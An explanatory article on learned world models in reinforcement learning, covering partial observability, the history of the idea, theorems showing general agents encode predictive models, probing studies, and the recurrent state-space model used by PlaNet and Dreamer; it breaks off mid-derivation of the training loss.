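# Learned world models and general intelligence: latent dynamics models in reinforcement learning and robotics

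## What a world model is and what is claimed for it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays a video game or a car that drives itself. From the current situation and a possible action, the model predicts the next situation. It can then combine that prediction with another action to predict the step after, so an agent can look several steps ahead before it moves. Engineers have long written such models by hand for machines whose physics they understand, but a learned model is trained on data, usually recordings of what an agent sensed, what it did and what it sensed afterwards. Many researchers hold that models of this kind underlie planning and generalisation, the ability to cope with situations unlike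 those met in training. Some also hold that nobody will build a general intelligence without one.

### The agent and its environment

A small wheeled robot in the hallway of an unfamiliar house is told to go to the kitchen, which it cannot see from there.

The state of the environment is everything about the house that affects what happens next. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, describes it in the company's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) as a complete account of the world at one moment, including the position and velocity of every object. In the robot's case, the state includes the walls, a chair left in the passage, whether each door is open, and the robot's own position and speed. The robot has no direct access to the state. It receives only an observation, here a single camera image of a hallway. It then takes an action, such as rolling forward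 a quarter of a metre, the state changes, and a new image arrives.

The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. On bare floorboards, P might assign a probability of 0.95 to the robot moving forward a quarter of a metre and 0.05 to its wheels slipping. If the front of the robot is against a shut door, P assigns nearly all the probability to the robot staying where it is. The robot does not know P, and a world model is a learned approximation of it.

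After each action the agent also receives a reward, a number that its designers choose to express the task. Suppose the robot loses 0.01 for every step and gains 1 on reaching the kitchen. The return is the total reward over the trip, so a trip of thirty steps has a return of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that earlier rewards count for more. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps the agent's information to an action. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state, assuming the agent follows a particular policy.

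Suppose the robot has two routes to the kitchen. The long route always takes forty steps and has a return of 0.60. The short route goes through a dining-room door and takes thirty steps if the door is open, for a return of 0.70. If the door is shut, the robot finds out only on arrival and has to turn back, which brings the total to seventy steps and the return to 0.30. If the door is open with probability p, the short route has an average return of 0.70p + 0.30(1 − p), which is higher than 0.60 only when p is above 0.75. The better policy therefore depends on how likely the door is to be open, which no camera image from the hallway shows.

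This problem is called partial observability, and its standard formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it with two probability distributions, one for the next state given the current state and action, and one for the observation given the state. Because a single observation may leave out what matters, the policy takes in the whole history of observations and actions, together with the task. Zhu adds that the history is useful even to an agent that can observe everything, since past transitions help it work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. For example, a robot that has slipped twice on a waxed floor has learned how slippery the floor is, which a picture would not have shown. But the history grows with every step, so designers usually have a network compress it into a latent state,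 a compact set of numbers that the agent uses in place of the raw observations.

An agent can learn a good policy in two broad ways. A model-free agent learns without an explicit model of the environment, by trying actions and adjusting its policy or value function according to the rewards that follow. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions do. It can use these predictions for planning, in which it compares the predicted outcomes of several action sequences before it acts. It can also use them for imagination training, in which reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) improves the policy on rollouts, the sequences of states that a model produces when it runs on its own predictions.

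The advantage of model-based methods is clearest when the task changes. A value function learned for reaching the kitchen is of little use for reaching the bathroom, because its estimates depend on the reward, which has changed. A model of how doors, wheels and walls behave still applies, because those have not changed. The drawback is that a planner relying on an inaccurate model may drive the robot into a wall. A model-free agent avoids errors of this kind because it doesn't predict the next state.

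### From Craik to LeCun

Quanta Magazine traces the idea of a world model to a monograph that the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik published in 1943, a dozen years before anyone coined the term "artificial intelligence". Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, which lets a person try out an action in thought and drop it if it turns out badly. Cognitive scientists still hold a version of this view. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) writes that people use their mental models to predict the results of possible actions, plan in unfamiliar situations, and consider counterfactuals such as "what would have happened if I hadn't stopped the car in time?"

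Early AI programs had world models too, but people wrote them. *Business World Model* (2026) cites Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who in 1971 encoded each action as an operator with preconditions and effects and treated planning as a search through the resulting changes of state. For the kitchen robot, "open the door" would require the robot to be beside a shut door, and its effect would be that the door is open. The method works as long as somebody has listed every relevant fact beforehand, which nobody can do for a house the robot has not yet seen.

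Around 1990, researchers began to learn the model instead. Jürgen Schmidhuber modeled an environment's dynamics with recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, which he published in 1990 and 1991, combined learning, planning and acting in one loop. A Dyna agent acts immediately on its current policy, then uses the resulting experience both to improve its estimates of which actions lead to reward and to correct its model of what those actions do. Between real steps, it uses the model to simulate experience from situations it has met before, and learns from this as it does from real experience. One real collision with a door can therefore inform many simulated approaches to it. Imagination training applies the same idea with a neural network as the model and, usually, longer rollouts.

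The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the whole programme in 1991, arguing that the world "is its own best model". A robot that can look at the chair doesn't need to predict where it will be. According to *No World Model, No General AI*, he held that intelligent behaviour could arise from a tight cycle of perception and action, with no explicit representation of how the world works. The essay argues for world models but concedes that the later success of model-free agents strongly supports Brooks. His point is strongest where the robot can look easily and undo its mistakes. It is weaker in the hallway, where the robot has to choose a route before it can see the door, and weaker still for a car on an icy bend.

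Two later works shaped the current debate. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the term "world models" with a system that combined compressed visual representations, a recurrent predictive model and a controller that chose actions, as summarised in *K-PWM* (2026). In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a design for an entire intelligent system that would reason and plan, with a predictive world model at its centre. The system would use the model to evaluate possible futures and choose actions by how well the predicted outcomes met its objectives. Much of what people now claim for world models goes back to this proposal.

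### One name for several things

The success of world models has broadened the meaning of the term. Zhu finds it "surprisingly ambiguous", and the September 2026 survey *World Models* calls it an umbrella term for systems that must meet very different scientific requirements, from controllers for game-playing agents to neural weather forecasters. The term has at least four common uses.

Researchers in reinforcement learning mostly use "world model" to mean a latent dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state rather than the next image. The latent state of a hallway might include the door and its hinges but not the wallpaper pattern. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines the model as one that predicts the next state from the current state and a candidate action. Examples include the recurrent state-space model used in the early Dreamer agents and the joint-embedding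 models that LeCun favours, which predict features of future observations without reconstructing the images.

Companies often use "world model" to mean a video generator that a user can steer. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up Decart generates video fast enough to match a user's actions frame by frame. Li calls such systems renderers and says that a generated drone shot of a city can look flawless from above, yet the buildings fall apart when somebody tries to drive between them.

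Li reserves the word "simulator" for systems that output the state itself, with geometry that withstands close inspection and physics that obeys Newton's laws. Her company's Marble turns a text prompt or a photograph into a three-dimensional scene. Its output includes the collision meshes that a physics engine needs to detect when objects collide.

The fourth use comes from research on the internal workings of neural networks. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) uses the term for a network's internal representations rather than its behaviour in tests. In this sense, a network trained only to continue sentences would have a world model of a house if its activations encoded which rooms adjoin each other, even if nobody could use the network to steer a robot.

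From here on, "world model" has the narrower meaning given in the opening sentence, a learned predictor of how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions. The response to actions is the critical part. A survey from June, also with the main title *World Models* (2026), counts it among the properties that separate world models from other predictive models, because it lets the model answer questions like "What would happen if I turned left instead of right?" The survey also says that the model must run for many steps on its own output.

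The narrow meaning excludes a weather model that takes no action as input and a network that merely continues a video. It also excludes a collision mesh, which describes a place but predicts nothing until a physics engine runs on it. An internal map of a house counts only if something in the network computes how the map changes when the agent acts. Steerable video generators qualify, though they may be bad models for a robot's purposes. According to the September survey, "local realism has advanced faster than counterfactual reliability", meaning that a model may predict a future that looks convincing but shows the wrong result of an action.

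### The 2026 definitions and Mitchell's doubt

The two most prominent advocates define the term differently. LeCun, who left Meta late in 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI) in Paris, said on the *Unsupervised Learning* podcast that "World model is quickly becoming a buzzword," as ABC News reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He uses the term to mean whatever enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", which is nearly the same as the definition adopted above.

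Li also regards the term as one of the "most overloaded" in AI. She proposes sorting systems by what they output. Renderers output observations, simulators output states, and planners output actions. She treats all three as projections of a single underlying understanding and expects one model to eventually do all three jobs. Her planners include vision-language-action models, which are policies made by training a model of images and text to output robot actions. Under the narrow definition, such a model is only a policy unless it also predicts the effects of its actions. The difference matters when someone cites a robot's success as evidence for world models, because the robot may have had a world model in Li's sense but not in LeCun's.

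In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this is "a very bad way to produce an action". His slides, hosted by French Tech Journal (2026), contrast agents that map a state directly to an action with agents that use a world model to search for an action sequence. They put language-model agents in the first group and AMI's own systems in the second. LeCun is building a company on the second approach, and his verdict on language models is open to dispute. Zhu observes that the text these models learn from is full of descriptions of events, actions and consequences, so training to predict the next word may also teach some prediction of consequences. Whether such a model uses that knowledge when it acts is an empirical question.

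Mitchell doubts that the term is clear enough to support the claims made for it, writing in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that it "doesn't have a single, agreed-upon, definition". Her doubt appears at greater length in "Could a new approach to AI finally deliver artificial general intelligence?", an English article that 蒋 (2026) condensed for Chinese readers in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. The original is almost certainly a *New Scientist* piece by Daniel Cossins, because 蒋's digest ends with a remark by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum that MIT News credits to an interview with Cossins.

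According to the digest, Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to mean whatever present AI systems lack. Researchers have not established what such a model should capture, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce intelligence that generalises. She expects real gains from world models and values compressed representations that an agent can simulate. But she thinks general intelligence also needs other things, including metacognition (a system's knowledge of what it does and does not know), and she worries that the industry will use the label to hide every remaining gap.

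Her worry has some basis, because enthusiasts differ in how much they claim for world models. According to a headline in TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, Google calls its latest video-generating model a "key stepping stone" to general intelligence. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on the Dreamer 4 agent, told Cossins that a system that could represent the rules of the world would already be extremely close to general intelligence, because it would have understanding. LeCun is more modest and regards the world model as one essential component of an intelligent system among others. Tenenbaum thinks human intelligence is itself world-modelling, but doubts that scaling up today's models will reproduce it. He says people run "many different models depending on the context, task and goal".

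### Three statements

The claim combines three narrower claims, and evidence can bear on it only once they are separated. People who argue about world models often shift from one to another.

1. Any agent that is general enough must encode a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its builders gave it one.
2. Training an explicit latent model is a good way to get planning and generalisation.
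3. What such models achieve in games carries over to the physical world.

The claim that general agents must contain a predictive model describes what competent agents have in common, and for certain kinds of agent it is a theorem. It does not favour any method of building them. If it holds, model-free training that produces a general agent also produces such a model, which weakens the argument for training one separately. Brooks could accept that his robots encode some predictions and still choose not to build a separate predictive model.

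The claim about method can be tested by experiment. The natural test is to give a model-based agent and a model-free agent the same experience and computing budget, then compare their performance, especially on tasks that neither saw in training. A win for the model-based agent would not prove that a world model is necessary, since a model can be useful without being necessary. A loss would not refute necessity either, since the model-free agent might have learned a predictive model inside its policy.

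Most such comparisons have used games, because a game restarts instantly, is easy to run and can't damage the agent. Zhu notes that real environments often offer neither easy interaction that an agent can reset nor an accurate simulator to take its place. This makes a learned model more valuable to a robot, which can use it to practice actions that would be too risky to try physically, such as climbing stairs. But it also leaves the robot with less experience from which to learn the model, and the robot must deal with doors, rugs and people that no designer arranged.

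## Whether a general agent must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised general agent must encode a predictive model of its environment. The other claims for world models lack a proof. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. It reverses planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, by deriving the model from a policy and its goals.

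### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the true state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot in a hallway would satisfy these conditions only if it could see the whole house at once, the house had a finite number of possible arrangements, and the floor never became more slippery, which would change the transition probabilities.

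The simplest goal is to reach some set of states now, at the next step, or eventually, with no deadline. Goals can form a sequence, such as going to the kitchen, then starting the dishwasher, then returning to the charger. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. A composite goal can combine several sequences with "or", and the agent achieves it by completing any of them.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Two numbers, n and δ, describe its competence. For every goal of depth up to n, it must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ) times the best any policy could achieve. If the best possible policy would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The agent can therefore meet this standard even on goals that no policy achieves reliably. The theorem sets no condition on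 the agent's architecture or training.

For any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error that shrinks as n grows or δ falls.

### Reading a probability from a bet

Suppose an experimenter wants to find the probability P that a stiff swing door opens when a robot pushes it, but may only give the robot goals and watch its first move. The robot has a lamp and a horn. The experimenter gives it the composite goal of either flashing the lamp and then opening the door at most k times in 25 pushes, or sounding the horn and then opening it more than k times in 25 pushes.

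The robot's first action commits it to one of the two bets. The robot can always return to the door for another push, because it can reach every state and has no deadline, so the outcome then depends on the door and hardly at all on the robot's skill. As the experimenter raises k from 0 to 25, the lamp becomes a better bet than the horn, and a perfect robot switches from the horn to the lamp at the median number of openings. Because the number of openings follows a binomial distribution, this median is within one of 25P.

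If P is 0.6, the door opens at most 14 times with probability 0.41, so at k = 14 the robot sounds the horn. It opens at most 15 times with probability 0.58, so at k = 15 the robot flashes the lamp. The experimenter subtracts a half from the switching point of 15, divides by 25 and estimates P as 0.58.

An imperfect robot with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. At k = 13 the lamp has a 0.27 chance of winning and the horn 0.73, so the robot must still sound the horn. By k = 16 it must flash the lamp. It therefore switches at 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 0.54 and 0.62. Allowing the robot to do only half as well as possible moves the estimate by at most 0.04.

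Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The experimenter never looks inside the robot. The robot also doesn't need to be good at every goal of depth n, because the proof uses only bets of this kind.

### How accurate the model must be

Each push takes two sub-goals, one to reach the door and push it and one for the outcome, and the opening signal adds another, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. For any n above 1 and any δ below 1, the error satisfies

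|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.10. Raising δ to 0.5 raises the limit only to 0.14, because the failure rate enters under a square root. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0, the limit is 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. A perfect robot offered the 25-push bets would flash the lamp at k = 0 for any door that opens on fewer than about 2.7% of pushes, so its choices would not distinguish a door that opens on 1% of pushes from one that never opens. Rare transitions may matter most in a house with a staircase, but Richens and colleagues accept that agents with some failures or a limited horizon may never have to learn them.

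For agents that are nearly perfect over long horizons, a second rate applies, with error scaling as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). Both rates describe the error of the same estimate. The general bound uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, so it is always valid but loose for good agents. Even at δ = 0, it shrinks only as 1/√n. The second rate replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve, which is a fair approximation only when δ is small and there are many pushes. At 25 pushes it doesn't help, since the constants in the proof give an error of about 0.12 for a perfect agent. At 1,000 pushes, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it gives 0.004, compared with 0.017 from the general bound.

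Both results constrain an agent's model tightly only if the agent is very capable. To estimate P = 0.5 to within 0.01, a perfect agent needs goals of depth 5,001 under the general bound and about 600 under the second rate.

At the other end of the scale are agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues show that these agents need no world model, because they only have to pick the best action for each goal, without knowing how much better it is. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1. This result gives some support to Brooks, whose robots reacted to what was in front of them.

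### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of randomly chosen actions, and queried them with a simpler set of bets. Every agent failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so the worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee.

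The method still worked. With goals of depth 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The researchers also measured the greatest goal depth n each agent could handle before its average shortfall from the best possible success rate passed 4%. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2). Average competence seems to be enough in practice, at least in an environment this small. Using deeper goals helped less and less. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents' own ignorance of the environment.

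According to the paper's appendix, each agent built an explicit model from its exploration and planned with it. The experiment therefore tests whether an outsider can recover a model from an agent that has one, and it can't show that an agent trained without a model ends up with one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, provide that test in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026). Their agents are model-free and learn action values, which estimate the total future reward after each action. An action's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the action might lead to. Agents normally use this relation, the Bellman equation, to learn values from experience. The researchers instead hold the values fixed and solve for the probability of each next state.

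Suppose pushing a door leads either to the dining room, worth 0.9 to the robot, or back to the hall, worth 0.5. If the robot values the push at 0.82, the door must open with probability 0.8. If both places were worth the same, as they would be if they were equally far from the goal, we could not infer this probability from the value of the push. A second goal somewhere else could give the two places different values. Letcher and colleagues prove that one typical goal is enough in a finite environment without chance. With chance, at least as many goals as states are enough, provided the rewards differ suitably.

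In practice, fewer goals were enough. In FourRooms, a small grid maze, researchers recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from agents trained on one goal, four when a random wind blew, and twenty when the maze sometimes teleported the agent. Four goals were also enough in Reacher, a simulated arm with a continuous range of positions. The accuracy of an agent's hidden model rose with its performance (rank correlation 0.98).

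This is better evidence that model-free training can produce a world model than the 2025 experiment. However, the method needs the agent's values and rewards as well as its behaviour, and the environments are still small.

### Random policies and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and fully observes its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, but the result for partial observability is narrower than the title suggests.

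The proof also works for randomising agents if δ is below 0.5. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between lamp and horn achieves at least half the best possible probability on every bet, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The error still shrinks as 1/√n, with larger constants. At depth 51, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.21, compared with 0.11 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

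Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent receives only observations, even if every state looks the same. The agent doesn't need to find its way, because if it acts at random for long enough, it will reach the door and push it the required number of times. Acting at random is therefore an optimal way to carry out either bet, and knowledge matters only at the first step, when the agent chooses between them.

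The proof depends on two features of the goals. They have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. They also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has done so, and someone who could see the true states would have to score its training. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal while knowing nothing about the dynamics. The extension therefore doesn't prove that an agent that acts well on what it sees must model what it can't see.

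Cifuentes also narrows the goals that the agent must master to those with two alternatives, such as "the next r pushes all open the door, or the next s all fail". The error then falls as (log n)/n for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Two other papers from 2026 apply more directly to the robot in the hallway because they concern what an agent must remember. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has the agent bet on what it will observe after a fixed series of actions, and requires it to do well only on average. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a clear margin, a successful agent's memory must distinguish them. Bets at even odds don't recover the probabilities, because an event with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another would draw the same bet in both. Varying the odds does recover them, with a typical error of at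 most 0.05 when there are ten settings of the odds and the agent chooses perfectly.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) considers an agent that could be in any of several environments and isn't told which. For example, two houses might have identical hallways, but in one the dining-room door is locked. If the correct turn differs between the houses and a wrong turn hurts performance enough, a near-optimal robot must arrive in the hallway with different memories in each house. It need not remember anything else about how the houses differ. To recover the local dynamics from the robot's memory, the paper has to assume that the memory also predicts how well the robot would do on a set of extra goals, chosen to test one step at a time. Competence alone only requires the agent to remember the distinctions its own tasks depend on, which can be much less than a world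 model.

### From the theorem to general intelligence

Richens and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem supports this under their definition of "general", which is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent chooses its actions deterministically from the current state and goal, and falls short of optimal, then for any δ below 1 its failure rate exceeds δ at some goal depth. This undercuts one of the more striking corollaries of the 2025 paper, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a highly accurate model if its horizon is long enough. People, the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts, surely don't keep their failure rate bounded as the horizon grows either, since they forget, get bored and give up on long goals even when they understand each step.

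Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent one transition at a time. They offer it bets that depend only on that transition and certify the transition if the agent does well. In their experiments, the certified error limit at a horizon of 100 was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the 2025 bound. However, the tester must already know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when the researchers put both at certified transitions. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it often got stuck in loops. This suggests an agent whose model is accurate in some places and poor in others, which is probably closer to real agents than uniform competence.

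Even for an agent that meets the full condition, the theorem establishes only that the information is in the policy. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the model consists of 2,000 probabilities, which the experimenter assembles from the agent's answers to a long series of bets. No part of the agent has to compute a next state, so if "world model" means a predictor that the agent itself can run, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has one, let alone as a separate module. In the Reacher arm experiment, for example, Letcher and colleagues extracted a model from an agent trained only on positions, then trained new policies entirely inside that model. The new policies reached target speeds almost optimally, so the original agent already contained the necessary information, but the researchers had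 to do a second round of training to use it.

The result still implies that learning a policy this good is at least as hard as learning the model, since the policy contains the model's information. That removes one motive for model-free methods, the hope of avoiding a difficult learning problem. But it doesn't make an explicit model any easier to train, and policies without one already control robots.

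The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what is now called the good regulator theorem, with the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem as saying that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, this means that each state of the system corresponds to one response of the regulator, though several states may share a response. Richens and colleagues object that all the states may share a single response, so a device that always does the same thing can count as a model.

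Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by showing instead that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer imposes this model from outside, and it may be trivial. The 2025 theorem on general agents is much stronger, because P̂ has to match the real environment to within a stated error. In both cases, though, it is an outsider who ends up with the model.

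In a more closely related result from 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent which copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The later theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, and Richens and colleagues point out that handling these requires strictly less knowledge. Suppose whenever the kettle boils, the kitchen window steams up within the same time step. A robot that has the joint probabilities of these events can plan for any goal in the kitchen as it stands. If someone fits a fan that keeps the window clear, the robot can't tell from those probabilities whether the kettle will still boil, because they would be the same whichever event caused the other.

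People surely take general intelligence to include coping with changed surroundings, so the causal result bears on it more directly. Mitchell counts counterfactual reasoning among the uses of human mental models, but neither result covers it. Nayebi proves that unless the environment is deterministic, even perfect performance on his tests doesn't in general settle counterfactual questions.

### Models inside sequence predictors

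Separate evidence comes from networks that only learn to continue sequences and never act in an environment. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network of the kind used for language models on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board. The network learned to continue games with legal moves. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to work out the contents of each square from the network's internal activations, and the probes succeeded. When the researchers edited the activations to change the encoded board, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the edited board.

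Two years later Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained similar networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The networks gave valid directions nearly 100% of the time, but the map the researchers reconstructed from their output contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets to force detours, accuracy fell to 67%.

Richens and colleagues raise two doubts about the probing method. A probe is itself a trained model, so some of the apparent knowledge may be in the probe. And an agent that responds sensibly to edits of its internal state is already behaving as if it had a causal model, so treating that response as proof of a model may be circular. They acknowledge that probes can find knowledge that an agent fails to act on. A map of the board is not by itself a predictive model.

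The 2026 theory helps explain why the Othello result looks so much better than the taxi result. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test. Predicting which moves are legal in Othello tests the position of nearly every disc, whereas predicting the next turn on a normal taxi ride tests a small part of the map, and a network can do it well with a wrong idea of the streets on either side. Consistent with this, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on randomly generated games formed a more coherent model than one trained on championship games, which contain fewer kinds of position. Lu and colleagues show that where an agent performs badly, it is possible to construct a false model under which the same behaviour looks competent, so a map reconstructed from behaviour alone may be wrong.

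It is harder to establish whether networks use such models to plan, and the best evidence comes from agents that act. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Using probes, they found that the agent's activations encoded where it would later move and which way it would push each box. By editing those activations, they could make it follow a different plan. This is direct evidence of planning in an agent whose designers never gave it a model, although it comes from one architecture and one puzzle.

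## Learning a latent state and its dynamics

A designer who wants an explicit model, rather than one implicit in a policy, must first decide what it should predict. It could predict the next camera image, but even a small 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and in an image of a hallway most of them describe wallpaper. PlaNet, the agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, compares 10,000 candidate action sequences of 12 steps each before every decision, so its model has to predict 120,000 steps. Instead of generating images, it predicts 230 numbers per step, less than a fiftieth of what an image would need. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) names these fast rollouts as PlaNet's main advantage, and the alternatives it tested were too slow to run with PlaNet's original planning horizon. Researchers have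 also suggested that errors build up more slowly in a compact space, though this is still a hypothesis.

The difficulty is that nobody tells the model which 230 numbers to keep.

### Three networks and a racing car

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, divided the problem among three networks and tested them on a top-down car-racing game. The game generates a new track for each trial and rewards the car for covering as many road tiles as possible in the least time. The game's threshold for solving it is an average of 900 points over 100 trials.

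The first network is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into 32 numbers. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the image from values sampled from those distributions. The second network is recurrent, with a memory of 256 numbers. It takes the current latent state, the action and its memory, and outputs a probability distribution over the next latent state. The third is the controller, which multiplies the 32 latent numbers and the 256 memory numbers by a table of weights and adds an offset to each result to set the steering, accelerator and brake. Its 288 × 3 weights and three offsets make 867 parameters, compared with about 4.3 million in the autoencoder and 422,000 in the recurrent network.

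Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 trips by a car taking random actions, trained the autoencoder on the images, and then trained the predictor on the compressed recordings. According to their preprint, *World Models*, training each of these two networks took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They trained the controller last, and only its training used the reward. An evolutionary algorithm tried 64 versions of the controller at a time, scored each on 16 trips, and generated new versions from the results.

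The full system averaged 906 points, with a standard deviation of 21, compared with 838 for the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard. Without the recurrent network's memory, the controller averaged 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a layer to that weaker controller raised its average to only 788.

The evidence suggests that the difference came from the recurrent network's memory rather than its learned predictions. A blog post also titled *World Models* reproduced the experiment and scored 860 with a trained recurrent network and 870 with the network left at its random initial weights. The post's explanation is that a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, and even an untrained recurrent network retains some information about earlier images. The controller used this memory only as an additional input and did not run the model forward in this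 task.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in training the parts separately, since the autoencoder had no information about which details mattered for the task. On a second game, based on *Doom*, it reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in detail, but on the racing game it failed to reproduce some of the road tiles that earn the reward.

### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet trains the compressor and the predictor together in an arrangement called the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which the first three Dreamer agents also use. The RSSM's latent state consists of a deterministic memory h and a random part z, which the model updates in a fixed order at every step.

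The memory comes first:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

Here f is a recurrent network that takes the previous memory, the previous random part and the action the robot has just taken. The new memory therefore reflects the turn but not yet the new camera image.

The model computes the prior, p(z_t | h_t), from the memory alone. The prior is a probability distribution over the random part, which the model predicts before receiving the current observation. If the door was open an hour ago, the prior might favour an open door.

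The posterior, q(z_t | h_t, o_t), is the corrected estimate of z_t after the new observation o_t arrives. An encoder network computes it from the memory h_t and o_t, and the model samples z_t from it.

Finally, several small networks, usually called heads, take h_t and z_t together as input. One reconstructs the image, one predicts the reward, and in the Dreamer agents another predicts whether the episode has ended.

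While the robot is acting, the model has images and draws z_t from the posterior. In a rollout there are no images, so the model draws z_t from the prior and feeds it into the next memory update. The image head is not used in rollouts; it provides a training signal for the rest of the model. For this to work, the observation must reach the heads only through the random draw of z_t. Otherwise, the network could copy the image straight from input to output, and the prior would learn nothing useful.

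### Why the state has two parts

A purely deterministic model predicts one future for each action sequence, but when the robot cannot see whether the door is open, the model needs to predict at least two. Hafner and colleagues add that a single confident prediction makes it easy for a planner to exploit the model's mistakes. A purely random model tends to lose information from a few seconds ago because it randomly resamples its entire state at each step. In principle, it could learn to set the randomness to zero for the facts worth keeping, but training may not find that solution.

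The researchers tested this by training PlaNet with the RSSM, with a deterministic recurrent network and with a purely random model on six simulated control tasks, using only camera images. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart that can roll out of the picture and catching a ball in a cup. Both the deterministic and random parts of the RSSM mattered on all six tasks, but the random part mattered more, since the agent did not learn without it. The researchers offer two possible reasons. The tasks may look random to an agent that can't see the full starting state, or the noise may favour plans that work even when things go slightly differently. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

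PlaNet's scores also give a rough measure of how much errors in the model reduce performance. The researchers ran the same planner with the true simulator in place of the learned model. After 1,000 episodes, planning with the learned model scored 821 on the cart task, against 850 with the simulator, and 662 against 656 on a running task. The gaps were largest on a task in which an arm reaches for a target (832 against 964) and one in which a finger spins an object (700 against 825). D4PG, a strong model-free agent, scored 985 on the finger task, but only after 100,000 episodes.

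### Deriving the loss

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model improves. A natural goal is for the model to assign a high probability to the images the agent actually recorded, given its actions. Computing that probability exactly would mean adding up every sequence of latent states that could have led to those images, which is not feasible. The posterior offers a way round. For a single step, leaving the memory out of the notation,

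ln p(o) = ln Σ_z q(z | o) · [p(z) p(o | z) / q(z | o)].

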